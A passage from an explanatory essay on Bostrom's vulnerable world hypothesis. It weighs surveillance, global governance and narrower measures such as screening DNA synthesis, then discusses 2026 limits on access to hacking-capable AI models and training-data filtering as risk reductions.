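He expects little from the first two. Stopping technological development would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back particular lines of work. Laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, but it would also make bombs easier to build. His broader principle is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. This shortens the period of exposure, but it cannot solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage permanently.

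Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats invention too much like a random draw. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers could steer away from the dangerous ones. But a map of undiscovered weapons would be just as useful to somebody looking for one.

Bostrom thinks changing motives fails because some weapons need only one willing user, so the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink to zero. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 to 10 per cent. This is consistent with the rule that halving a factor halves H, because he is estimating whether devastation happens at all when nobody knows how many attackers it would take. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or a billion, so he spreads the required number of attackers evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual changes the outcome only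 if the required number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. That gap is 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent of a range of six. The estimate leaves out the value of delay, although half as many attackers would take about twice as long to do the same damage.

Bostrom makes an exception for the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only the staff of one kind of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs could reduce the danger noticeably and give others time to prepare for when anybody can use it. Motives also matter more when the actors are a few powerful states. Two nuclear rivals would be much less worrying if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

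### Watching everybody

That leaves policing and governance. Punishment cannot deter the apocalyptic residual, so the police would have to catch people while they were still preparing. Bostrom illustrates what this could require with a "High-tech Panopticon", his deliberately Orwellian name for a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He adds that it might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

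Bostrom considers global governance necessary as well, because one country that refused to police its people could be enough to cause a pandemic. If that country had 1 per cent of the world's would-be attackers and every other country stopped all attempts, H could fall by a factor of 100 at most, and by less if attackers moved there. Governance would also have to restrain the states themselves, and the record on that is poor. Bostrom notes that after decades of effort the nuclear powers have agreed only to limited disarmament, though everyone accepted that the threat was real and the weapons had cost more than ten trillion dollars.

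He says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger. His paper does not recommend building the Panopticon. He suggests that in practice it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures. The table below sorts these and some of his other suggestions by factor.

| Factor | Measures | Main limit |
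|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | DNA synthesis sold as a service by a few closely monitored providers; licences for amateur genetic engineering | Useless if the ingredients are already everywhere |
| Chance that each tries | Background checks on staff in some laboratories; a higher chance of getting caught | Some people cannot be deterred, and one may be enough |
| Chance of success | Tracking of key materials and equipment; suppliers who check their customers; better systems for whistleblowers | Differs between countries, so attackers can choose the laxest |
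| Share that become catastrophic | Monitoring for outbreaks; stronger public health services; air filters | Some weapons may have no defence |
| Years exposed | Slower work on dangerous technologies, faster work on protective ones | Protection may never become possible |

A narrow measure, such as limiting who can synthesize DNA, can greatly reduce risk. If anyone can buy a synthesis machine, every owner is a potential source of a pathogen. A handful of firms making DNA to order could still supply researchers while refusing to make dangerous sequences. The experts surveyed in 2025 thought that compulsory screening of orders, combined with safeguards on AI models, would remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds. Bostrom warns that measures like these cover only some of the possible dangers and may work only for a while.

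### False alarms

A system that looks for rare attackers will usually flag far more innocent people than attackers. In a world of eight billion people with one attacker per million, a screen that flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 7,920 attackers and about eight million innocent people.

| | Attackers | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | almost 8 billion |
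| Flagged | 7,920 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | almost all |

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker, so locking up everyone flagged would mean locking up about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet that ratio, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. For a flagged person to have even odds of being an attacker, it could wrongly flag only about one in a million.

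Like every probability in this subject, the error rate also needs a time period. If the screen ran daily and made independent mistakes each day, it would flag 31 per cent of innocent people within a year.

A second check would greatly reduce the number of innocent people still flagged. If investigators cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the screen and wrongly released 5 per cent of the attackers, about 80,000 innocent people and 7,500 attackers would remain, a ratio of roughly 11 to 1. This assumes that the investigators don't repeat the screen's mistakes. What happens to the people flagged also matters, because arresting eight million people would itself be a catastrophe, whereas politely questioning them would be a nuisance.

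Even this intolerably harsh screen would miss 80 attackers. With easy nukes, they could destroy 80 cities, a third of the number needed for devastation as Bostrom defines it, so the screen would prevent it. But if a single release of a pathogen were enough to cause devastation, 80 attackers would be far too many. To reduce the expected number of successful attackers to 0.1, the screen could miss no more than one in 80,000 attackers.

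Screening only the people with the means avoids most of the false alarms. Among the 30,000 people whom Esvelt thought capable of assembling a virus, the same screen would wrongly flag about 30. Investigators could look into 30 people carefully without anything like the Panopticon. But once the skill spread beyond the original group, this screen would miss anyone newly capable of assembling a virus.

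### Fewer actors, each with more power

The main objection to reducing the number of actors is that those who remain hold more power and may cause a catastrophe themselves. The total hazard rate is then a sum:

hazard from everyone with access + hazard from those who control access.

Restricting access lowers the first term and raises the second, so it helps only if the fall is larger than the rise.

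In the running example, 100,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which produces a hazard of 0.1 a year. Limiting access to 1,000 of them cuts this to 0.001. If the authority that enforces the limit has a 2 per cent chance per year of abusing its power catastrophically, the total is 0.021, still far below 0.1. But if each person's chance is only one in 100 million, the same policy raises the hazard twentyfold, from 0.001 to about 0.02. The policy leaves the total unchanged when each person's chance is about one in five million per year. Estimates of the per-person probability are too rough to show whether the real figure is above or below that.

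How long each danger lasts also matters. Suppose a vaccine would end the 0.1 annual hazard after ten years, for a total H of 1. An authority that gives up its powers when the vaccine arrives adds 0.2, much less than it removes. One that keeps them adds 0.02 every year, and after about fifty years it has added more than it removed. Bostrom himself quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that home surveillance cameras, even if activated only by warrant and used lawfully for years, would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

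Critics think the second term is large. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, opposes worldwide surveillance because it would make totalitarianism more likely, including permanent totalitarianism, though its author expresses low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might sustain "an unshakable totalitarian regime". Such a regime need not kill 15 per cent of humanity or halve world output, so it might not count as devastation under Bostrom's definition. Anyone who thinks it would be as bad as devastation has to add it to the definition before comparing the two terms.

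The two terms are also connected if Ćirković is right that oppression enlarges the apocalyptic residual. If surveillance stopped nine attempts out of ten but made ten times as many people want to attack, it would achieve nothing, though a tenfold increase seems unlikely. Ćirković recommends deradicalization instead, which he thinks could at least buy time.

Nielsen doubts that the Panopticon's benefits would outweigh its harms, and suspects that there are other ways out, though he does not yet know which is most promising. He still asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Most surveillance systems have had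 little outside oversight and no competition, so he thinks they could be much improved. But he is "extremely uneasy" that technical solutions of this kind shift power towards the people who build the technology.

Bostrom's defenders say that critics often attack a stronger claim than he makes. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique, points out that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and ties the case for it to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Ćirković prefers other measures but defends Bostrom in a similar way against a 2023 reply by Hobson and Corry. He reads Bostrom as proposing powers that grow with the size of the threat.

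Bostrom suggests that society could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, because a dangerous recipe might spread within days while the system would take many years to build. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might keep society from building a worse one in a panic.

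That last argument is plausible, but a careful system could also help people build the worse one sooner. The disagreement matters much less for the narrow measures. A firm that refuses to synthesize a smallpox gene gains hardly any power over anybody, so the second term barely rises. The measure is therefore worthwhile even if the per-actor probability is very low.

### Limits on access to AI models in 2026

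AI companies faced the same choice in 2026 with models that are good at hacking. In April, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of the public, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Restricting access limits the number of actors, and the repairs lower the chance that a later attack succeeds. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not release the model publicly because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June. That quadrupled the number of places from which the model could leak, but the number was still far smaller than the number of people who use a public model.

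The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within weeks. Finding a flaw makes attacks harder only after somebody repairs it. By 22 May, Anthropic could confirm repairs to only 75 (14 per cent) of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to the maintainers of open-source software. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the low number of repairs "weird" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic had already given some reasons in its May report: the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed, it had probably missed some repairs, and several maintainers were short of time. Mozilla was much faster and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

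Schneier on Security also says that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, withholding it hardly reduced the number of people who could find them. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws but says they are worse at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. The restriction therefore probably limited exploitation more than discovery.

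It also concentrated power slightly. In May, Anthropic knew of more than 1,200 serious open-source flaws that it had not seen fixed, including 827 that it had not yet reported. Anyone who stole its list of these flaws would not have needed the model to find them.

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time only until others catch up. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, defenders would have time for one or two 90-day rounds of repairs.

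The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the chance of success instead. Before publishing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro (the files that let others run and modify it), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of training. To measure the effect, it gave the model known flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and three attempts to write a working attack for each (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0 per cent.

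If real attacks became less successful in the same proportion, the hazard from this model would fall by about a tenth. The effect could be larger for long attacks. If an attack required ten steps of this difficulty, its chance of success would fall from 37 to 12 per cent. The effect could also be smaller, because an attacker can keep trying or retrain the model on the missing material. Maier notes that the released model is still much better at these tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The release raised the chance of success compared with the open models attackers already had, and the filtering made the increase smaller.

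Moonshot argues that its new Kimi model does not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", since stronger closed models had been public for at least three months, and that open weights help defenders check old software. The comparison leaves out the control that developers keep over closed models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) points out that a developer who hosts a model can cut off users, watch for misuse and improve the safeguards, all of which are harder once the weights have spread.

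Open weights therefore increase the years exposed. Suppose a hosted model and an open model each add 0.01 a year to the hazard rate. If the hosted model's developer discovers the danger and withdraws the model after three months, it adds 0.0025 to H. If five years pass before better defences make the open model harmless, it adds 0.05, twenty times as much. Nobody has measured this effect, but the AI Security Institute calls the hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has more reason to test it thoroughly first than one who can still withdraw it.
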